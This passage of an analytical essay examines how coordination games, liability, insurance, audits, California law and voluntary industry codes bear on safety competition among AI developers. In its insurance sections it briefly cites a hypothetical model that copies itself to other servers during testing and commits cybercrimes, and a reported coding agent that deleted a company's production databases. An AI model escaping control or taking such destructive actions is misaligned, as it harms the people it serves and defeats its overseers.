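Only 24 of these groups had six or more members, and none of them came close to 7. Groups of three already did much worse than pairs. This weakens the argument that the small number of frontier developers makes cooperation easy, since four companies would not be an especially small group in this game. The players were mostly students who could not talk to one another, whereas companies have staff to monitor their rivals and much more at stake. Weber notes that communication helps small groups, but that large ones still struggle to coordinate even when they can talk.

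Coordination also depends on how much effort costs. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) discusses an experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in which pairs chose effort levels between 110 and 170. Each player earned a fixed amount for every unit of the pair's lower effort and paid for every unit of their own. When a unit of effort cost a tenth of that amount, players coordinated well on 170. When it cost nine tenths, they chose 110 about half the time, even though the set of equilibria was the same. Rival developers might therefore agree on precautions that require little sacrifice, such as reporting incidents to one another, but fail to agree on ones that require a larger sacrifice, such as delaying a release.

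Weber found a way to get larger groups to cooperate. He started with pairs and gradually added people until each group had 12, on a schedule everyone knew in advance. In some sessions, newcomers saw the group's lowest choice in every earlier round, and everybody knew they had seen it. Several of these groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. None of the groups that started with 12 members managed this, nor did any whose newcomers had not seen the history.

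Today's frontier developers could try something similar by establishing good habits now and making their record visible to companies that catch up later. But Weber decided when each person joined, and developers can't control when new rivals appear. A newcomer might also know the record and still have different interests, which was not possible in Weber's game.

Large groups can also succeed by choosing their own members. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge, in a game where larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups making the maximum effort, often after small "seed" groups had set the standard and won over doubters. This is encouraging for industry clubs whose members benefit from one another's care, but less relevant when one careless developer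 can cause a catastrophe, because leaving a group does not protect anyone from those who stay.

### Recovering from a bad start

Some groups can recover after everyone has fallen into low effort. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) describes experiments in which four people played the employees of a firm and chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. Employees lost 5 points for each hour they worked hard, and everyone received a bonus for each hour put in by the member who worked hard for the fewest hours. The bonus was 6 points per hour for the first ten rounds and then changed.

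With a bonus of 6, an employee who raises their effort from 0 to 10 hours gains 10 points if the other three do the same, and loses 50 if any of them does not. To expect a net gain, the employee needs to be 94 per cent sure of each colleague. With a bonus of 14, the possible gain is 90 points and the employee needs to be only 71 per cent sure. (Brandts gives 76 per cent, which is roughly right for a bonus of 11.) Zero effort is still an equilibrium with the higher bonus, but the group can escape it more easily.

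*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006) reports that most groups fell to low effort at first and that coordination improved when the bonus rose. Large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached higher effort, lowering the bonus had little effect.

If AI developers behaved the same way, a modest, temporary reward for safety could have lasting effects. Market-led governance would then be much more plausible, because customers or insurers would not have to cover the full cost of high standards forever. But the result applies only to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would go back to cutting corners as soon as the reward ended. The groups also had only four members, and the person who changed the bonus was not a player.

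### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The first is trust, meaning each company's confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs. Let $a$ be a company's payoff if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if it alone does not cooperate, and $d$ if neither does. When $a$ is greater than $c$ and $d$ is greater than $b$, as in a stag hunt, their condition for cooperating means that the company must be at least this confident in its rival:

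$$\frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

In the earlier example with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, this came to 44 per cent. The next table shows how it falls when one payoff changes by 0.4:

| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth 0.4, not 0 | 36% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone is worth −2.2, not −2.6 | 29% |
| Low advantage | Building alone is worth −1.4, not −1.0 | 36% |
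| Shared downside | Building together is worth −2.2, not −1.8 | 29% |

Customers who pay more for safe products increase what developers gain when they all meet high safety standards. The threat of lawsuits reduces the advantage of cutting corners on safety, while a close race increases it.

If one company shows that it trusts another, Askell and colleagues expect the other to trust it more in return, but distrust spreads in the same way. They also point out that a company may break an agreement unintentionally, by failing to foresee the results of spending too little on safety, and that its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept its word. Forgiving an apparent breach can keep a single misunderstanding from ending the cooperation, but it also gives cheaters more time.

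A conditional commitment reduces a company's risk of falling behind. A developer might promise to stop at a certain level of capability as long as three named rivals do, and to resume if any of them goes further. It would then hold back alone only until it noticed that a rival had continued. How well this protects the developer depends on how well rivals' compliance can be verified, for example by outside evaluators with access to unreleased models or to records of computing use. If the promise takes effect only when every competitor has signed, one company could block it by refusing to sign, as with the agreement to share a race's winnings.

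The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more detailed scheme, which Lawfare describes. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models once they are notified. They resume when they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. No developer has to guess what the others intend, because the same test result is the signal for all of them to stop.

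Responding to what rivals do may be too slow in a short race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then do whatever their opponent did last. Unsafe developers move $s$ times as fast but have a setback with probability $p_r$.

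When a large prize is close, everyone is better off being safe if $p_r > 1 - 1/s$, but safe behaviour spreads only if $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast ($s = 1.5$), these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, the population becomes unsafe even though everyone would be better off safe. Adding developers who copy their opponents does not change this when the prize is close. In a much longer race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, adding them can help safe behaviour survive even if unsafe developers are seldom caught.

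### What competition law allows

The players in the minimum-effort experiments could not make agreements. AI developers can talk to one another, but competition law limits what they may agree to. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a joint promise to delay new products. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, even under public pressure, because there is no agreement. The legal risk of Alaga and Schuett's scheme depends on how firmly it commits companies to pause. A firmer commitment gives rivals more assurance but also increases the legal risk.

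Agreements between companies to slow down deserve legal scrutiny because they may reduce competition at customers' expense. Companies could also write safety standards that keep newcomers out. Askell and colleagues answer that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research and development. Their argument works well for shared tests and warnings about security flaws, but less well for a pause, which limits the research itself.

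Legal uncertainty may deter even harmless cooperation. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they do not collaborate more. Lawyers may not be the whole explanation, since a legal objection is also a convenient excuse for avoiding a burdensome agreement.

The US government used to give companies more guidance on collaborating with competitors. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines that included a "safe harbour", a promise not to challenge most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in late 2024, at the end of the Biden administration. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts that the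 administration said the guidelines were no longer reliable for the public. ICLE, a think tank, wants the agencies to restore the safe harbour, but the leading AI developers together would probably hold too much of the market to qualify.

The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and accepted comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). In its comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), another think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, which developers did not then have. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, had said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*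 (2026) reported.

The agencies could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. Lawfare suggests they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which means weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. This would help developers that already want to cooperate. It would not give a developer a reason to sign if it puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and its own threshold is 10.

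## Whether customers, insurers and auditors reward high standards

A developer that sees no reason to sign a safety agreement may still take the same precautions if doing so is profitable. Carmakers advertise safety because some buyers will pay extra for it. If customers, insurers and auditors rewarded careful AI developers in the same way, market-led governance would depend much less on developers taking more precautions than self-interest calls for.

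### The safety that competition leaves out

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has pointed out that competition already leads companies to take any safety precautions that help them win. He suggests that discussions of races use "safety" to mean only the remaining precautions, those that don't improve a company's performance.

A bank, for example, will leave a supplier whose model gives wrong answers or leaks customers' data, but it gains nothing when the developer trains the same model to refuse to help attack a hospital. Some precautions serve both commercial interests and public safety. A developer guards its model's weights because rivals would like to have them, but the public might lose far more from a theft than the developer would.

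Buyers don't always pay even for their own protection. Ford once sold seat belts as a $27 option, and only 2 per cent of its buyers took it.

Tsoy shows that competition can lead companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies have chatbots that might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that trains its chatbot better makes fewer costly mistakes, so it can take business from the others, especially if their services are similar. The agencies together overspend because part of what each gains is only what its rivals lose.

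The company that supplies the model has a weaker incentive. Suppose it could spend 10 million dollars on training that would save ten agencies 2 million each. If it can recover only 40 per cent of the total saving through higher fees, it would get back 8 million and lose 2 million, so it doesn't do the training. Tsoy finds that a supplier may spend too little for this reason, even if the industry's own profit is all that counts.

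In these examples, the agencies suffer from their own mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt other people. After reviewing the economic research, Trout concludes that market pressure often encourages care when customers would be hurt, and that the largest gaps it leaves are for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers cannot punish the developer by refusing to buy the model, because it is not yet on sale.

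### The race to the top

Anthropic says it wants to start a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. This race would supply the safety that competition leaves out only if it spread precautions that protect outsiders to the developers least inclined to take them.

Some safety practices have spread between companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were pressing for such documents at the time, so it is hard to know how much competition contributed. California law now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The first company to adopt a precaution may have its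 greatest effect by showing legislators that the precaution is practical.

Outside security testing also spread, although Irregular's mistakes spread with it. Restraints that require more sacrifice have spread less. Several companies still publish their model weights, xAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, and Irregular's tight deadlines suggest that longer testing has not become a selling point. So far, developers have copied precautions that require little sacrifice, or that customers and governments ask for. This helps, but it leaves out much of what is needed against a weakest-link risk.

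### What buyers can see

Even customers who want a safe model may not be able to recognise one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His example was second-hand cars, and the argument is known as the "market for lemons", after the American word for a bad car.

Suppose a business would pay 100 dollars a month for a model it knew to be safe and 60 for one it knew to be unsafe. The safe model costs 85 to provide and the unsafe one 50. If half the models on sale are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay no more than the average value, 80. Careful developers then lose 5 dollars on every sale, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Once buyers realise that only unsafe models are left, they will pay only 60. Careful developers can cover their costs only if at least 62.5 per cent of the models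 are safe, which raises the average value to 85.

A good reputation can prevent this collapse. The research that Trout reviews finds that companies take less care when it is harder for customers to see how safe a product is, and that reputation often partly offsets this. But reputation works less well when there are more competitors.

Whether customers, insurers and auditors reward high standards also depends on whether they notice failures. A shop soon finds out that its chatbot has promised the wrong refund, but a developer that guards its model weights badly can look as safe as any other until somebody steals them.

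Large buyers can demand evidence that ordinary customers never see. Trout reports that developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance before large businesses will deal with them. Those businesses could also ask for test results or an auditor's report. But a company's purchasing department checks for risks to the company. Government departments have more reason to ask about harm to the public, but their questions put no pressure on a developer that doesn't want their contracts.

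### Liability and firms that cannot pay

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. This encourages care only if they can trace the harm to the developer and collect the money.

Suppose a developer worth 5 billion dollars has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 100 billion dollars of damage. A safeguard costing 200 million a year would halve that chance. On average, it would prevent 500 million of damage a year, but the owners would save only 25 million because they can't lose more than the company is worth. They would not pay for it unless the company were worth at least 40 billion.

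Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that such companies take less care. A company with few assets has one reason to spend more on precautions, which is that the money might otherwise go to victims, but this matters little when an accident is very unlikely.

In 2025 Trout considered which AI developers could pay a claim of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, that most start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI's position was uncertain. These figures are out of date, since by autumn 2026 investors had reportedly ordered six times as many Anthropic shares as the company was offering, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.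 Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the biggest developers can afford many liabilities, but that a major incident could still overwhelm them. Being judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, is therefore mainly a problem for smaller developers and in the very largest disasters.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, works out how much liability it would take to stop two players from deploying a dangerous AI too early. The AI works with probability $\pi$ and is then worth $V$ to whoever deploys it first. Otherwise, each player loses $D$. Deployment costs $I$. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

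$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger. Since $D$ cancels out, this happens as soon as $\pi V > I$. Someone who cared about both players would wait until $\pi V > I + 2(1-\pi)D$. Now suppose that the leader alone must pay a further sum $P$ if the AI fails. It then waits until

$$\pi V > I + (1-\pi)P,$$

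and this matches the better rule when $P = 2D$.

Suppose $I$ is 10 billion dollars, $D$ is 500 billion and $\pi$ is 90 per cent. A player with no liability deploys once the prize is worth 11 billion, but it should wait until the prize is worth 122 billion. A liability of 1 trillion would make it wait that long, while a liability of 200 billion would make it wait only until the prize is worth 33 billion.

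Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks liability would work best for severe but survivable disasters. The formula also covers only the two players. If others would lose $E$ in total, the liability has to be $2D + E$.

Tan would make developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Because this penalty is certain, it can be smaller than one that applies only after a failure. By the same algebra, a penalty of $2(1-\pi)D$ would be enough, or 100 billion in the example. But how well the scheme worked would depend heavily on who issued the certificates.

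Tan's model also shows a problem with the race to the top. A player that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which equals $D$ times the difference between the two AIs' chances of success. If the player expects its own AI to work 95 per cent of the time and its rival's 90 per cent, the premium is 25 billion. That is more than the 10 billion cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even without a prize. If two developers each believed their own AI was safer, both would hurry to deploy.

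### Insurance in 2026

Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a premium that a company pays this year. If insurers charge careful companies less, those companies have an immediate reason to take precautions. An insurer can also refuse to cover companies that don't meet its conditions. Car insurers jointly fund a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how good AI practices could similarly become industry standards as companies seek lower premiums.

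Insured companies may also become less careful because the insurer will pay for their mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect. The insurer therefore has to see what precautions a company takes and estimate how much they reduce the risk.

The risk of a catastrophe is especially hard to estimate because there are few past losses to learn from. Even if ten developers operated for five years without a catastrophe, the usual statistical standard wouldn't rule out a yearly risk of almost 6 per cent for each of them. A fair premium for a policy that pays 20 billion dollars could therefore be anywhere from close to nothing to over 1 billion dollars a year.

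AI losses are also harder to insure when many businesses share a model. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing 1 million dollars through an AI fault. If the faults are independent, an insurer that covers them all will pay about 100 million a year and almost never more than 130 million. If the businesses all use one model and its faults hit everyone at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 10 billion in the other. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single 400 million dollar loss but not thousands of claims from one AI provider's error.

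Insurers have started to limit coverage for generative AI. Many American companies have a general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard wording for these policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and advertising claims. Narrower versions exclude only advertising and similar claims, or only claims about a company's products and completed work, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to a count cited by Hunton.

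Insurers do not necessarily use the AI exclusions they file. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" the ones it had requested, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until companies began to renew their policies.

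Cyber insurers have gone the other way. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the leading ones now state explicitly that they cover AI, but a company with $5 million of insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. Insurers also usually write these policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. Because no intruder was involved, a cyber insurer might not have had to pay.

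A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the paper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist. Even small policies are somewhat useful, because insurers often test a model in simulations before setting a price, which amounts to an audit.

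These gaps don't all make AI less safe, because a business that has to bear its own AI losses may choose its supplier more carefully. It doesn't have the same reason to be careful about losses to outsiders, and Trout finds that insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes that hurt them. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and their coverage limits are far too low for a catastrophe.

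Trout therefore wants a legal insurance mandate that focuses on catastrophes, preferably with coverage from a specialist insurer that the developers own together, like the mutual insurers in nuclear power. Developers could not meet it by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has a stake in the subject.

### Who chooses the auditor

Auditors could solve the lemons problem by inspecting developers and telling buyers which ones are careful. But buyers would have to trust the reports, and developers usually choose and pay their own auditors.

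Suppose a developer falls short of a standard, and each of five honest auditors has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing the shortfall. If an outsider picks one auditor, the developer has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can try all five and publish only a favourable report, its chance rises to 67 per cent. Strict auditors may also lose customers to lenient ones. A rule against paying more for a favourable result does not fix either problem.

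An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, makes this objection to several American proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, but the developers would usually still choose which ones. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that wrongly approves a careless developer loses its own money.

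An insurer has a better incentive than an auditor, but the size of the policy still limits it. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover wants to prevent accidents, but pays the same whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion. Compulsory insurance would therefore need high minimum limits, which insurers don't yet offer. Competing insurers may also charge too little to win customers, which Trout lists among the past failures of insurance as a form of regulation.

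### Private regulators with a public licence

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan for regulatory markets, a government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. It then licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve those results. Every AI company covered by the scheme must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, while the government checks the results and can withdraw a licence.

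Ball's scheme is voluntary:

1. A law lets the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them.
3. That body checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than usual.
4. If it does, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models cannot sue the developer under tort law, the ordinary law of accidents and injuries.
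5. The developer remains subject to other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

Ball wants certifiers to assess whole companies, not just individual models, so they could examine systems that a developer uses only internally. Certifiers could also pass safety information between competitors, who face antitrust risk if they share it directly.

Suppose certification costs a developer 50 million dollars a year and protects it from lawsuits that would cost 80 million on average. A developer that could pay those damages in full should get certified, but a small one that could pay only 10 million before going bankrupt would have little reason to. Certification is therefore least attractive to the judgment-proof companies that liability already fails to deter.

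Leicht argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that if a developer believes its next system will transform the world, it may not expect today's courts to matter afterwards. If the developer in the example sees a 50 per cent chance of this, it values the protection at 40 million and stays out. Leicht admits such situations would be rare, but thinks many of the ways AI could go badly wrong would arise in them.

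Leicht supports market-driven governance in general but has two more concerns about Ball's version. Governments might exempt models they consider important to national security. And because developers join only to escape lawsuits, the scheme gives politicians a reason not to improve liability law.

Defenders of private regulation argue that the alternatives are worse. They say legislators and officials understand AI less well than developers do, and fixed rules quickly go out of date. Ball sees liability as a "casino" with almost random results, so he doesn't want to rely on it alone. He also warns against expecting any system to control AI completely, and aims for "a modicum of order". He proposes government supervision of certifiers to address the risk that developers will choose lenient ones.

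That answer is reasonable, but it requires officials who can tell when a certifier is too lenient. The case for private regulation starts from the claim that officials lack this expertise. Leicht similarly argues that governments would have to keep their own experts to recognise which systems need checking before release, and worries that they would let this expertise decline once private bodies did most of the work.

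### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to put something like Ball's plan into law. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill. The AI Frontiers essay describes a version that would have given developers protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The essay says the bill failed, but the governor signed a much-changed version on 9 September 2026.

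California legislators considered creating a state commission on AI safety. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have published minimum standards based on existing law and "advanced" standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Buyers and insurers would have had an official way to recognise developers that did more than the law required.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no commission, no advanced standards and no protection from lawsuits. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". These organisations must report each year on their methods and any changes in their funding. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. If a developer audited to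 a recognised standard is sued, the court can consider the audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive.

AB 1405, signed the same day, covers the auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters, the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell the audits covered by the law. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

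Together the laws should make AI audits more trustworthy and help careful developers prove that they are careful. The laws do little about careless developers, which can decline an audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards requirements for AI audits.

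## Voluntary safety codes without sanctions

Developers can decline to sign a safety code, just as they can decline an audit. Even so, many industries have regulated themselves by writing codes and persuading a good number of companies to adopt them. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an especially closely studied example. For more than a decade after its launch in 1989, it had no compulsory outside checks, and the industry's association said it had never expelled a member. It is therefore a good test of whether an industry can raise standards without sanctions such as fines or expulsion.

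### Why firms join codes and then ignore them

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding is harder to overcome in large groups, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own contribution. Suppose a safety programme costs a firm 10 million dollars and brings its industry 50 million in public goodwill, which firms share in proportion to their sales. In an industry of 20 equal firms, each would get back 2.5 million from its own programme, so none would start one. A firm with 30 per cent of sales would get back 15 million, so it would go ahead even if the others did nothing.

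Olson therefore expected small groups with one large beneficiary to cooperate, and large groups to fail unless they could punish free riders or offer contributors benefits that outsiders did not get. Trade associations do offer such benefits, including training, market information and group discounts (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*). Economists have often tested Olson's theory, but their results conflict, as King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, their 2000 study of Responsible Care.

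In 1965, James Buchanan published a theory of clubs, which supply things that members share but can keep from outsiders, such as a private swimming pool. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash later applied it to voluntary codes. In their account, members share a reputation. If customers and regulators trust members more than other firms, a company has a selfish reason to join, and the public benefits from the precautions the code requires. But members have to earn that reputation, so the club must find and expel those that ignore the rules.

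Suppose membership is worth $B$ to a firm, following the code costs $c$, and a member that ignores the code has a probability $q$ of losing its membership. A firm that complies gets $B - c$, and one that shirks expects $(1-q)B$. Complying pays only if

$$c < qB.$$

If membership is worth 10 million dollars a year to a firm and compliance costs 4 million, the club has to catch and expel more than 40 per cent of shirkers each year to make shirking unprofitable. If it never expels anyone, a firm that considers only its finances will adopt only the parts of the code it would have adopted anyway.

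Clubs can also go wrong earlier, when firms decide whether to join. King and Lenox observe that membership works like insurance, because a company accused of causing damage can show that it followed accepted practice. This protection is worth most to the companies most likely to cause damage. Suppose membership would save a firm 25 million dollars if it faced a large claim. A dirty firm with a 10 per cent chance of such a claim each year would gain an expected 2.5 million a year from joining, while a clean firm with a 2 per cent chance would gain half a million. If the dues are 1 million a year, only the dirty firm joins. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme to attract the least desirable members because outsiders cannot tell good members from bad.

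Enforcement can solve both problems. If the association made the dirty firm spend 5 million a year to meet the code, that firm would stay out. Membership would then be a more reliable sign of quality, and if this were worth another million a year to the clean firm, it would join.

### The code that followed Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company could therefore do little on its own to repair its reputation.

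The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. They covered subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbours, but set no limits on emissions or accidents. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

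Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could in principle revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it preferred to contact slow members and offer help. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this leniency partly to antitrust rules, which often restrict the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

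It was reasonable to think that Responsible Care could work without sanctions. Chief executives of leading companies could embarrass laggards at meetings. Managers might come to see the community around a plant as part of their responsibility, and workshops could spread techniques that saved money and reduced waste. The industry also had companies like the large beneficiary in Olson's theory, such as DuPont, which had so much to lose from the industry's bad name that it gained by joining regardless of what smaller firms did. But Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems in the programme while it was still young.

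### Who joined

To find out who joined, King and Lenox used reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

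Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members in 1990, as Olson's theory predicts. So were companies that polluted more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox's estimates imply that a firm that was average in every respect had about a 3 per cent chance of being a member. The chance was about 5 per cent if its emissions were one standard deviation higher, and about 9 per cent if it was one standard deviation larger or its branch of the industry was one standard deviation dirtier.

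This is evidence of mild adverse selection. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them, so the programme did not collapse as a market for lemons can. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

### What happened to pollution and accidents

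Like King and Lenox, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members with other chemical companies, in two studies published in 2013. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* examined toxic emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

| Study | Sample | Years | Estimated effect of membership |
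|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 firms | 1987–1996 | Emissions fell no faster, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1,759 firms | 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms | 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |

Toxic emissions from the whole industry, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. After Responsible Care began, emissions from firms outside the programme fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' emissions fell less than 2 points faster. This may be because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the companies that had not joined.

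King and Lenox compared the programme's members with similar non-members and found that members improved more slowly. When they instead compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left in those years, so the second comparison relied on little data. They conclude that the programme probably had no positive effect on emissions, and make only a tentative case that it had a negative one.

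Companies that chose to join may also have differed from the rest in ways that King and Lenox could not measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost the company less, because it would already be doing some of what the code involves. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be more likely to belong to the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. They used such differences to estimate the effect of membership separately from the effect of being the sort of company that joins. The method assumes that Dow would not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

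They found that membership raised pollution by 15.9 per cent. Since the average plant was reducing its pollution by 4 per cent a year, that increase would offset three to four years of progress. If the estimate is right, the most likely explanation is that membership protected companies from outside pressure, so they made less effort.

The size of this estimate depends heavily on how researchers compare members with other companies. In an earlier draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. Before any adjustment, air pollution per employee had fallen by 11.8 per cent a year at member companies and 2.6 per cent a year at others. It is safer to conclude that the original programme did not reduce pollution than that it increased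 it.

The accident study is more favourable to Responsible Care. In the raw data, members' plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, but they also tended to be larger and more dangerous. Using a method similar to that of their pollution study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme instead of 1.32, a fall of 69 per cent. When they simply matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the fall was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Measured against the raw accident rate, that would be a reduction of a little under 30 per cent.

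There are good reasons to prefer the smaller estimate. The sample contained only 304 accidents, and in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents. They also estimate that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants but 6.70 of the kinds most closely related to the code, which is impossible because the second group is a subset of the first. Separate calculations can produce such a contradiction when there is too little data to estimate either number precisely. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of about 180 million dollars a year, so the benefit could still be important.

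### Why the results differ

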